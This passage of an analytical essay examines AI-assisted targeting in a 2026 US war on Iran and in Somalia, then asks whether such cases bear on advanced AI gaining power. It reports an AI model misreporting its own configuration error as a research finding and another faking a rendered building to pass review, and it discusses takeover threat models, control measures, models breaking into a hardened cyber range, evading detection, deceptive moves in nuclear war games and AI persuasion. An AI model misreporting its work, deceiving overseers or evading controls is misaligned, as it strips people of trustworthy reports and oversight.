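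Other advisers were more confident. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* reports that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly told Trump they could manage any complications. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the attack a rare chance to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme. Vice President JD Vance wanted to negotiate first, arguing that sanctions were already hurting Iran and that Trump would have more legitimacy for a swift attack if talks failed. Trump considered this but preferred the Pentagon's more "decisive" options.

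Leaked warnings tend to look better after a failure, and Gabbard's came out only in August, through anonymous sources, when the war was going badly. The council's assessment is harder to dismiss, because newspapers reported it in March, when the outcome was still uncertain. The forecast wasn't difficult, though, since air attacks alone have rarely brought down a government. Trump also had some reason to distrust the agencies, which had been wrong about Kabul in 2021 and Kyiv in 2022. Richard Goldberg, who had worked in Trump's first White House, called an intelligence assessment "almost like an op-ed".

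Gabbard gave her warning to the president in person, but it made no difference. In 1964, by contrast, Johnson's advisers had left analysts' doubts about bombing out of a briefing. Gabbard was an unlikely person to deliver such a warning, because in 2025 she had fired the council's acting head after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans.

### What Maven did

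The attack began on 28 February. American forces ran it with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir had built for the Pentagon. Military Times and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen.
2. Software classifies the objects it detects and suggests possible targets.
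3. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, summarises relevant documents, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.
4. Maven recommends weapons and estimates needs such as fuel. Staff put the strike together by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.
5. A person approves the strike.

The Iran war was the first use of Claude in major war operations, according to The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti's sources say the military already had a list of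 fixed sites, compiled over decades, and used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. If they are right, much of the first day's work was ranking and scheduling targets that people had chosen years earlier.

The pace of the strikes was new. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the scale at nearly double that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in May that Maven had supported strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 340 a day.

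The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, uses a figure of around 500 targets a day for the opening weeks and calculates that each got just under three minutes of thought. But this assumes a single team working through the targets one at a time, day and night. A hundred teams working in parallel would have had almost five hours for each target. Nobody outside the military can tell how rushed the reviews were without knowing how many people did them. The Air Force's eventual goal, which Arquilla puts at 1,000 targets an hour, would leave even a hundred teams only six minutes per target.

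Dan Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British targeting doctrine separates two questions that a system such as Maven can easily blur. A legal adviser says whether the armed forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether they should. Maven helped with the first question. In the published accounts, people advised on whether to fight Iran and on what Iran would do next. Palantir hopes that language models will one day suggest strategies, but Albergotti reported in March that they could not yet do so.

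The Pentagon had also neglected the much simpler calculation of matching its operations to its supply of munitions. Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

### From the first strikes to the blockade

The opening strikes killed Khamenei. In March Iran's leading clerics chose as his successor his son Mojtaba, whose views are reportedly even more hard-line. Iran attacked American bases and allies in the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz. In June, with Qatar and Pakistan mediating, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that included a ceasefire. The ceasefire took effect on 18 June and broke down on 8 July. American forces then bombed the area around the strait for two weeks, saying they were responding to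 Iranian attacks on merchant ships.

Trump suspended those strikes on 24 July. The news site Axios reported that Cooper had told the White House the targets were "mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, applies this to the whole list of targets in Iran, but other accounts of the same report suggest that Cooper meant only the campaign near the strait. According to Güngör (2026), in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*, he thought that campaign had achieved its purpose and that more strikes would be pointless without a return to full-scale war. The Russian site Mail.ru adds that about 20% of the targets from the original campaign were still untouched. If the 13,000 targets already struck were the other 80%, more than 3,000 remained.

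Cooper's advice was only one reason for stopping. Caine warned that the United States was running short of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, and that the shortage could expose American troops and allies to retaliation.

Since then the United States has relied mainly on sanctions and a naval blockade of Iranian ports, though the two sides still exchange strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. Iran has not published the full list. Officials' statements suggest it includes an end to the sanctions and blockade, the release of frozen assets, compensation, and guarantees against further attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Trump says he no longer needs a deal. Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026)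 reports that Qatari and Emirati officials met Vance on 3 December to try to revive the talks, and that Qatar's prime minister admitted mediation sometimes reaches a stalemate.

### What the bombing achieved

The administration gave several, sometimes conflicting, reasons for the war. Trump and his officials said they had to set back Iran's nuclear programme or prevent a ballistic missile attack. Hegseth denied that the aim was regime change, while Trump said he would like to see it and called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

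The strikes must have made it harder for Iran to build and fire missiles for a while. The Arms Control Association counts more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among those hit. But Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November, and in December the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said it was rearming. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Donald Trump's Ego-Driven "Excursion" Has Crashed Into Reality*, points out that air forces failed to stop German V-1 and V-2 launches in the Second World War and Iraqi Scud launches in 1991. Mobile launchers are hard to find, and Iran is large and mountainous. Iran may also have had some analytical help. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, the Shanghai company MizarVision was publishing satellite pictures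 in which AI had labelled American aircraft and air defence batteries, and Iran later attacked some of the places shown.

American aircraft also hit Iran's naval forces, but this did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran can threaten tankers from the shore with mines, drones and missiles. Cooper said in July that the bombing had "significantly degraded" Iran's ability to attack merchant ships. In November Britain's maritime monitoring centre still recorded at least 17 attacks, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Shipowners will keep their tankers away even if they expect only a few hits. The strait was open before the war, so fully reopening it would only restore what the United States had in February.

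Trump wanted an agreement that would restrict Iran's nuclear programme indefinitely. As early as August he was considering declaring victory without one if the strait reopened, and by December he still had no agreement. Bombing can destroy buildings and equipment, but it can't make a government promise not to rebuild them. Gabbard had feared that Mojtaba Khamenei might be keener on a nuclear weapon than his father was, and it is unclear from outside whether he is.

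The attackers killed the supreme leader and many senior officials and commanders within hours. This was probably the most impressive feat of targeting in the war. The government survived, much as the National Intelligence Council had expected, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the regime, stayed in control.

The war arguably succeeded on narrower terms. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that air power may well be enough if the attacker wants to devastate nuclear sites and missile forces for a few years and accepts having to do it again. By August the fighting had killed 18 American service members and an estimated 3,000 Iranians. American losses were low compared with those in Vietnam or Iraq. Trump argues that the blockade now keeps Iran in check without more bombing or a deal. American forces had turned back 163 ships by early December, and Iran's foreign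 minister has admitted that sanctions are harmful and costly.

At the start, however, Trump set broader terms than these. He demanded unconditional surrender and expected the war to be over within six weeks. If the blockade eventually makes Iran give way, it will be because of the navy and the sanctions, which did not depend on a targeting rate of 1,000 a day.

Speed may even have weakened the threat of further bombing. Such a threat works partly because the other side doesn't know how bad the bombing will be. In an argument summarised by Small Wars Journal, an analyst named Schmitt says that a country that has already bombed heavily can threaten only more of the same, which its enemy has just shown it can survive. Schmitt also thinks Iran's decentralised leadership adapted quickly to Khamenei's death. On this view, a system that gets through the target list faster also uses up the threat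 faster. The argument is plausible, but a slower campaign would have given Iran more time to hide its weapons, and there is no way to test which would have worked better.

### The school in Minab

On the first day a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arquilla puts the death toll at 150 and O'Connor at 156, and both say that 120 of the dead were children. Military Times, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. The highest figure, over 175, comes from OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). This is the weakest of the four sources because it is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents.

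The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its compound. Satellite pictures show that a wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the Pentagon's early findings told CNN that Central Command had taken the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

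The OECD blames Maven's recommendations in its summary, but Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who maintained the target list. In their account, the base had probably been on the list for years, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If a reviewer had noticed anything odd, software could have compared old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. An internet search would also have found the school, which had its own website.

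The evidence so far favours Albergotti's account of how the school got onto the list. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Military Times. But these figures have little bearing on Minab if the target came from an old database, because ranking a list by importance does not correct an address that is ten years out of date.

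It is less clear why nobody caught the mistake. Arquilla blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo and calls the strike a "man-machine failure". O'Connor cites reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Any of these could have contributed. Blaming people rather than software doesn't settle the question, because a faster system gives the same people more targets to check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that armed forces don't get AI tools that help prevent civilian deaths because they rarely ask for them.

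### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, published a study of Maven's first use in combat. The early version of Maven recognised objects in drone video, and the Pentagon introduced it in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes there before and after that date. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the two rows above them.

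| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is weak evidence on its own, because only about nine of the earlier strikes harmed civilians and a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

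The extra strikes are also hard to attribute to Maven. Earlier in 2017 Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. His administration relaxed that rule and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any AI.

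Maven may not have been in use at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that special operations troops in Somalia thought the software was useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the American military told researchers that it has "no way of knowing" which strikes relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

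The same lack of records undermines the claim that AI protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to protecting them, but he found no evidence that it had reduced harm in Somalia. He also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. The detection did not show who was inside. A survivor later said that he and two friends, who both died, had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his account.

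### Did the AI fail, or the strategy?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the targeting systems did what commanders wanted by finding as many valuable military targets as possible. He blames leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Air Force had made a similar mistake with Igloo White by counting trucks instead of cargo.

Arquilla puts more of the blame on strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's homeland rather than on its troops in battle. American bombing flattened Pyongyang without winning the Korean War, and failed again in North Vietnam. Air Force generals have told him they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing work. He expects AI to help more by supporting troops directly. In Ukraine, one operator can oversee several drones, and software completes the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. He also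 thinks AI is good at managing supplies and predicting when aircraft will need repairs.

His explanation has the advantage of covering the campaigns that failed before AI existed. But he concedes that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to withdraw from Kosovo in 1999. The attacker's demands may matter more than how well it bombs, since Serbia's president could give up a province and stay in office, whereas Iran's leaders had heard Trump call for their overthrow.

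In *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now*, written while the two governments were negotiating, the military historian Phillips O'Brien said the United States had lost the war in record time and called boasts about AI's decisive role nonsense. He still expects autonomous systems to dominate future wars. Calling the war a defeat seems premature while Iran is under blockade and none of its seven conditions has been met, but he is right that the early boasts were about damage and that the damage did not decide the war.

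The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, blames the technology more than the others do. He argues that language models are poor at strategy because they lack a deep understanding of the world, cope badly with new situations and flatter their users. Flattery is a danger with a president whose advisers already tell him what he wants to hear. The other two complaints are harder to reconcile with AI systems that now forecast world events over the next few months about as well as the best humans. More importantly, Marcus only presumes that the Pentagon used AI to plan its strategy, and the published accounts of Trump's decision don't support that.

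The nearest thing to evidence for his view is a CNN report from September. AI-generated intelligence had led American officials to believe wrongly that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after sending forces to compel an inspection, according to Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article. One of CNN's sources said the incident had almost started a war. The failure was serious, but it concerned a ship's cargo rather than how to defeat Iran.

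The war is therefore good evidence that faster targeting does not make up for a bad strategy. It doesn't show whether AI could have found a better one, since nobody seems to have asked it to. One of Marcus's readers later claimed to have asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, just before the war whether the United States could replace Iran's government with one it found tolerable, and to have been given odds of basically zero. A single anecdote proves very little, but if Trump had received the same answer from an AI in February, it would only have repeated what the National Intelligence Council had already concluded.

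## Do these cases tell us anything about advanced AI?

Some people find the record of failed analysis reassuring. If well-trained Americans with the best computers of the 1960s could not get their way in Vietnam, perhaps a far more capable AI could not take control of the world either. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments such as Lyndon Johnson's had much more analytical capability than their opponents.
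2. They still failed to get the outcome they wanted.
3. They failed because events were hard to predict, opponents adapted and leaders ignored good advice.
4. An AI would meet the same obstacles, so it would fail too, however capable it was.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Washington had more data and computing power than Hanoi, but it was not clearly more intelligent. North Vietnam's leaders had already beaten the French, knew the country and correctly expected the Americans to tire of the war first. They also made serious mistakes. In 1968 they hoped the Tet offensive would set off a general uprising in the South's cities, but none came. The war was mostly a contest between people of similar ability with very different equipment, so it cannot show what would happen if one side reasoned far better than the other, the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

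The computers did no reasoning. The machine that graded South Vietnamese hamlets applied fixed tables to questionnaires, and nothing in that procedure checked whether bombing was making the hamlets less secure. A simple comparison would have pointed to the answer, and a modern AI with access to the data could have run it in an afternoon. Readily available AI reasoning would probably prevent many failures of that kind. It would help less in cases like the bombing of North Vietnam, where officials already had good forecasts and went ahead anyway.

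The analysts in these cases could only advise, but an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can run commands, send messages and spend money without waiting for an official to act. If Vietnam went wrong mainly because leaders ignored correct advice, it is poor evidence about agents that don't need a leader's approval. Failures caused by chance or by an adaptive enemy are better evidence, because chance and adaptive enemies would trouble any planner.

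AI can also be copied and run fast. Speed helps most where thinking takes up most of the time. Suppose a government needs two weeks to analyse a round of bombing and ten weeks to see how the enemy responds. Instant analysis would shorten the cycle only from twelve weeks to ten. For a hacker who needs two weeks to devise an attack and a minute to see whether it worked, it would shorten the cycle from two weeks to a minute. Copies help most where failures do little harm. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts may not be independent, and people who fail at a coup rarely get to try again.

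Finally, people remember failures better than successes. Historians have written many books about Vietnam, but few people have heard of the analysis that persuaded the Admiralty to sail larger convoys. If good analysis raised the number of successes in 100 operations from 50 to 60, a historian who studied only the 40 failures might conclude that the analysis had achieved nothing.

These objections seriously weaken the argument, but they don't show that an AI would succeed. North Vietnamese work crews could cut another road through the forest without outthinking the analysts in Thailand. To run a country, an AI would need many people to cooperate, or machines to replace them. As Barak and Edelman argued, the people resisting it would have AI too, although this helps them only if their AI is nearly as good and does what they want.

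### Tools and judgment

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that intelligence leads directly to power. They argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops being a coherent idea once capability and power are separated. In their view, people could limit an AI's power even as its capability grew, through methods such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

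History gives some support to the view that intelligence alone is a limited source of power. People 20,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but they could change far less of the world because they lacked the technology that later generations built up. An AI would not have to wait for that technology, because it already exists and much of it is connected to the internet. But the AI would need access to it, so a great deal depends on whether it can get around the limits people set.

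Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay instead distinguish prediction from judgment. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, they divide a decision into four parts: data about the situation, prediction from the data, judgment about what to do given one's goals and values, and action. Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that both are often lacking in war. They expect armies that rely more on AI to also depend more on people.

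Suppose software gives a 70% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 30% chance that it is a farm truck. Let B be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of destroying a truck with its driver. A strike does more good than harm only if 0.7 × B exceeds 0.3 × C, so C must be less than about 2.3 times B. If better software raises the probability of a launcher to 95%, C need only be less than 19 times B. Better prediction makes more cases easy to decide, but it cannot show how much worse killing a farmer is than failing to destroy a launcher.

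*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) calls human judgment a strategic liability as well as a strength. If an army's AI depends on good data and sound judgment, an enemy has a strong reason to corrupt the data and confuse the people making the judgments.

This account convincingly explains why a general with Maven still needs a sensible strategy. It is less reassuring about an AI with its own goals, which would not need officers to tell it how much a farmer's life is worth and would act on its own judgment, however bad.

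### Breaking into computer networks

Capability should turn into power most easily on computer networks, because an AI agent can act on them directly and often see within seconds whether something worked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

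Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task. Each model started without login details on a machine connected to the network. The institute told it to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research department's part of the network, and gave it no further help. The models that succeeded formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The table combines these results with the number of runs, taken from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

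| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, though a model with a 78% success rate would still have a 5% chance of the same result.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without the intermediate steps they should have needed. But many real companies have old, neglected systems that Zero Energy lacked, and some of those would be easier to attack.

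An intruder controls a network only if it can stay there after the owners start trying to remove it, and the institute did not test that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives a reason to doubt that this ability has improved as much as the ability to break in. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The same model then beat the institute's hardened network in every completed run, so the result depends heavily on what a tester means by "hardened" and where the attacker starts.

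In July 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* lists the break-in among incidents that have raised fears of AI slipping out of human control.

Defenders can use the same models. For $168, a company could use one to search its own network for weaknesses before an attacker does. But someone has to fix what it finds, and replacing an old payroll system takes much longer than 15 hours. This delay may favour attackers for some time, even if both sides have equally good AI.

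Of all the recent evidence, the Zero Energy result best supports the view that better reasoning brings power. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while newer models succeeded every time in the same setting. The conditions were similar to those that helped the convoy analysts: quick feedback, a clear measure of success and many chances to try again. But the newer models only gained access to an undefended network, which is well short of control.

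### Research and freelance work

Controlling anything larger than a network would involve a lot of open-ended work, such as planning, hiring, negotiating and noticing when something has gone wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of that work.

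The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. American officers made a similar mistake in Laos when they took a low sensor count as a sign that few trucks were moving.

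In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer versions of both models also fell short of the standard for employees, as did four other models.

The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's, and the score is the percentage that are at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began in October 2025 and 16.1% about eight months later. The score therefore doubled roughly every three months, although a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

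The researchers needed human judges because the AI judge they tried gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which the AI judge did badly. An organisation that used AI both to do its work and to check it could therefore overestimate its progress, much as MACV did with its body counts.

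None of this is control, since a client can always refuse to pay. The limits in these cases look temporary, so they give little support to the view that the world limits what intelligence can do. Chaos theory cannot explain a cluttered chart or a badly chosen setting. Human professionals already do these jobs well, and the gap between them and the best AI has been closing fast.

### Simulated nuclear crises

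War games are a better test of whether an AI can get its way against an opponent. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked like this:

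1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do.
2. It announced a move and privately chose one, which could be different.
3. Both moves took effect at the same time.
4. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move it was knew this was an accident.

The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline, which made a large difference. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

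| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game even though it had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear strength. It usually said it would show restraint and then did, so its opponents learned that they could safely push harder. When a deadline would otherwise have meant certain defeat, it escalated suddenly and won most of the time. Payne concludes that an arsenal is useless if the other side thinks its owner won't use it.

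The models often predicted one another well until an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before losing to a nuclear attack. Israeli commanders had drawn a similar conclusion from Hamas's past restraint.

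Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 moves that involved nuclear threats or weapons. Rostow believed that the threat of bombing would move Hanoi, and a player who acted on that belief would have done badly in this tournament. However, no model chose any of the eight moves that made a concession, even when it was losing. Real governments do make concessions, so the low success rate may reflect a peculiarity of the models, or of a game in which giving way meant losing.

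The study has other weaknesses. Twenty-one games is a small number, the deadlines came with different scenarios, and none of the three models was among the strongest by late 2026. The leaders had no parliament or public to worry about, and a game ended when one side won, so nobody had to govern afterwards. Like Vietnam, the tournament matched players of roughly similar ability. It supports the view that opponents who change their behaviour limit what analysis can achieve, but it can't show how a much better strategist would have done.

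In 2022 researchers at Meta tested an AI against people who were free to refuse to cooperate. They entered a program called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. It succeeded partly by persuading humans to work with it, which supports the view that intelligence brings power. But its human allies risked only losing a game, and nobody could change the rules.

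### Persuasion

Outside a game, an AI without money or weapons might still get power by talking people into things. In one of the largest experiments on this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, a larger gain than tailoring the arguments to each person. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an average of about 16 points, mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

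Opinions about candidates were harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around 10 points.

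These effects are large for a single conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part. If a chatbot shifts people by 4 points and only one voter in twenty talks to it, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. Rival parties could also run their own chatbots, which would cancel some of the effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. The experiments show that AI can influence opinion, but they don't settle whether it could get people to act against their interests, because participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer. The head of the electric company might have told a researcher that he sympathised with farmers and still refused to build Lyndon Johnson's power lines. But extra training made the models more persuasive, which suggests that they had not yet reached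 a limit.

### Handing over decisions

An AI wouldn't need to break in or persuade anyone if people gave it authority. In November 2026 AI companies argued publicly about whether people should do so. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) covered the dispute for Axios. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios's sources said many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, and that executives at other companies were pushing back. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called losing all control of the future in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch".

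Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. He said that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He thought that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if those supporters were right, and that they should not let AI govern them for the same reason. He distinguished this from letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

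The Straits Times reports that he did not address some of his earlier remarks. In a February interview, he said he wanted to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who gave orders to humans and other AIs. These remarks don't clearly contradict his reply, because the first could apply to a surgical procedure without applying to a government, and the second was a prediction rather than a recommendation.

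His distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain in practice. Ranking targets is a task, and in Iran a person still approved each strike that Maven proposed. But if officers had only a few minutes for each target and nearly always agreed with Maven, its ranking would in effect determine what the United States bombed. An organisation can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, by handing over many tasks, each for a good reason.

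The institutional view seems most clearly right about AI when it comes to delegation. Enthoven shaped the American missile force because McNamara wanted his advice, and AI systems are getting authority in much the same way, by being useful to people who have it. This suggests that human institutions may not hold back a capable AI the way they held back the CIA's analysts on Vietnam. Those analysts told officials things they didn't want to hear, whereas a company has strong reason to welcome software that does its work faster.

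So far, people can mostly take back the authority they give AI, so AI doesn't have control. That may get harder as people come to depend on it. Johnson could downgrade Komer's old White House post without much trouble because the rest of the government could carry on without it. By contrast, Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. To keep up that pace without Claude, people would have to write at least ten times as much code as they did then.
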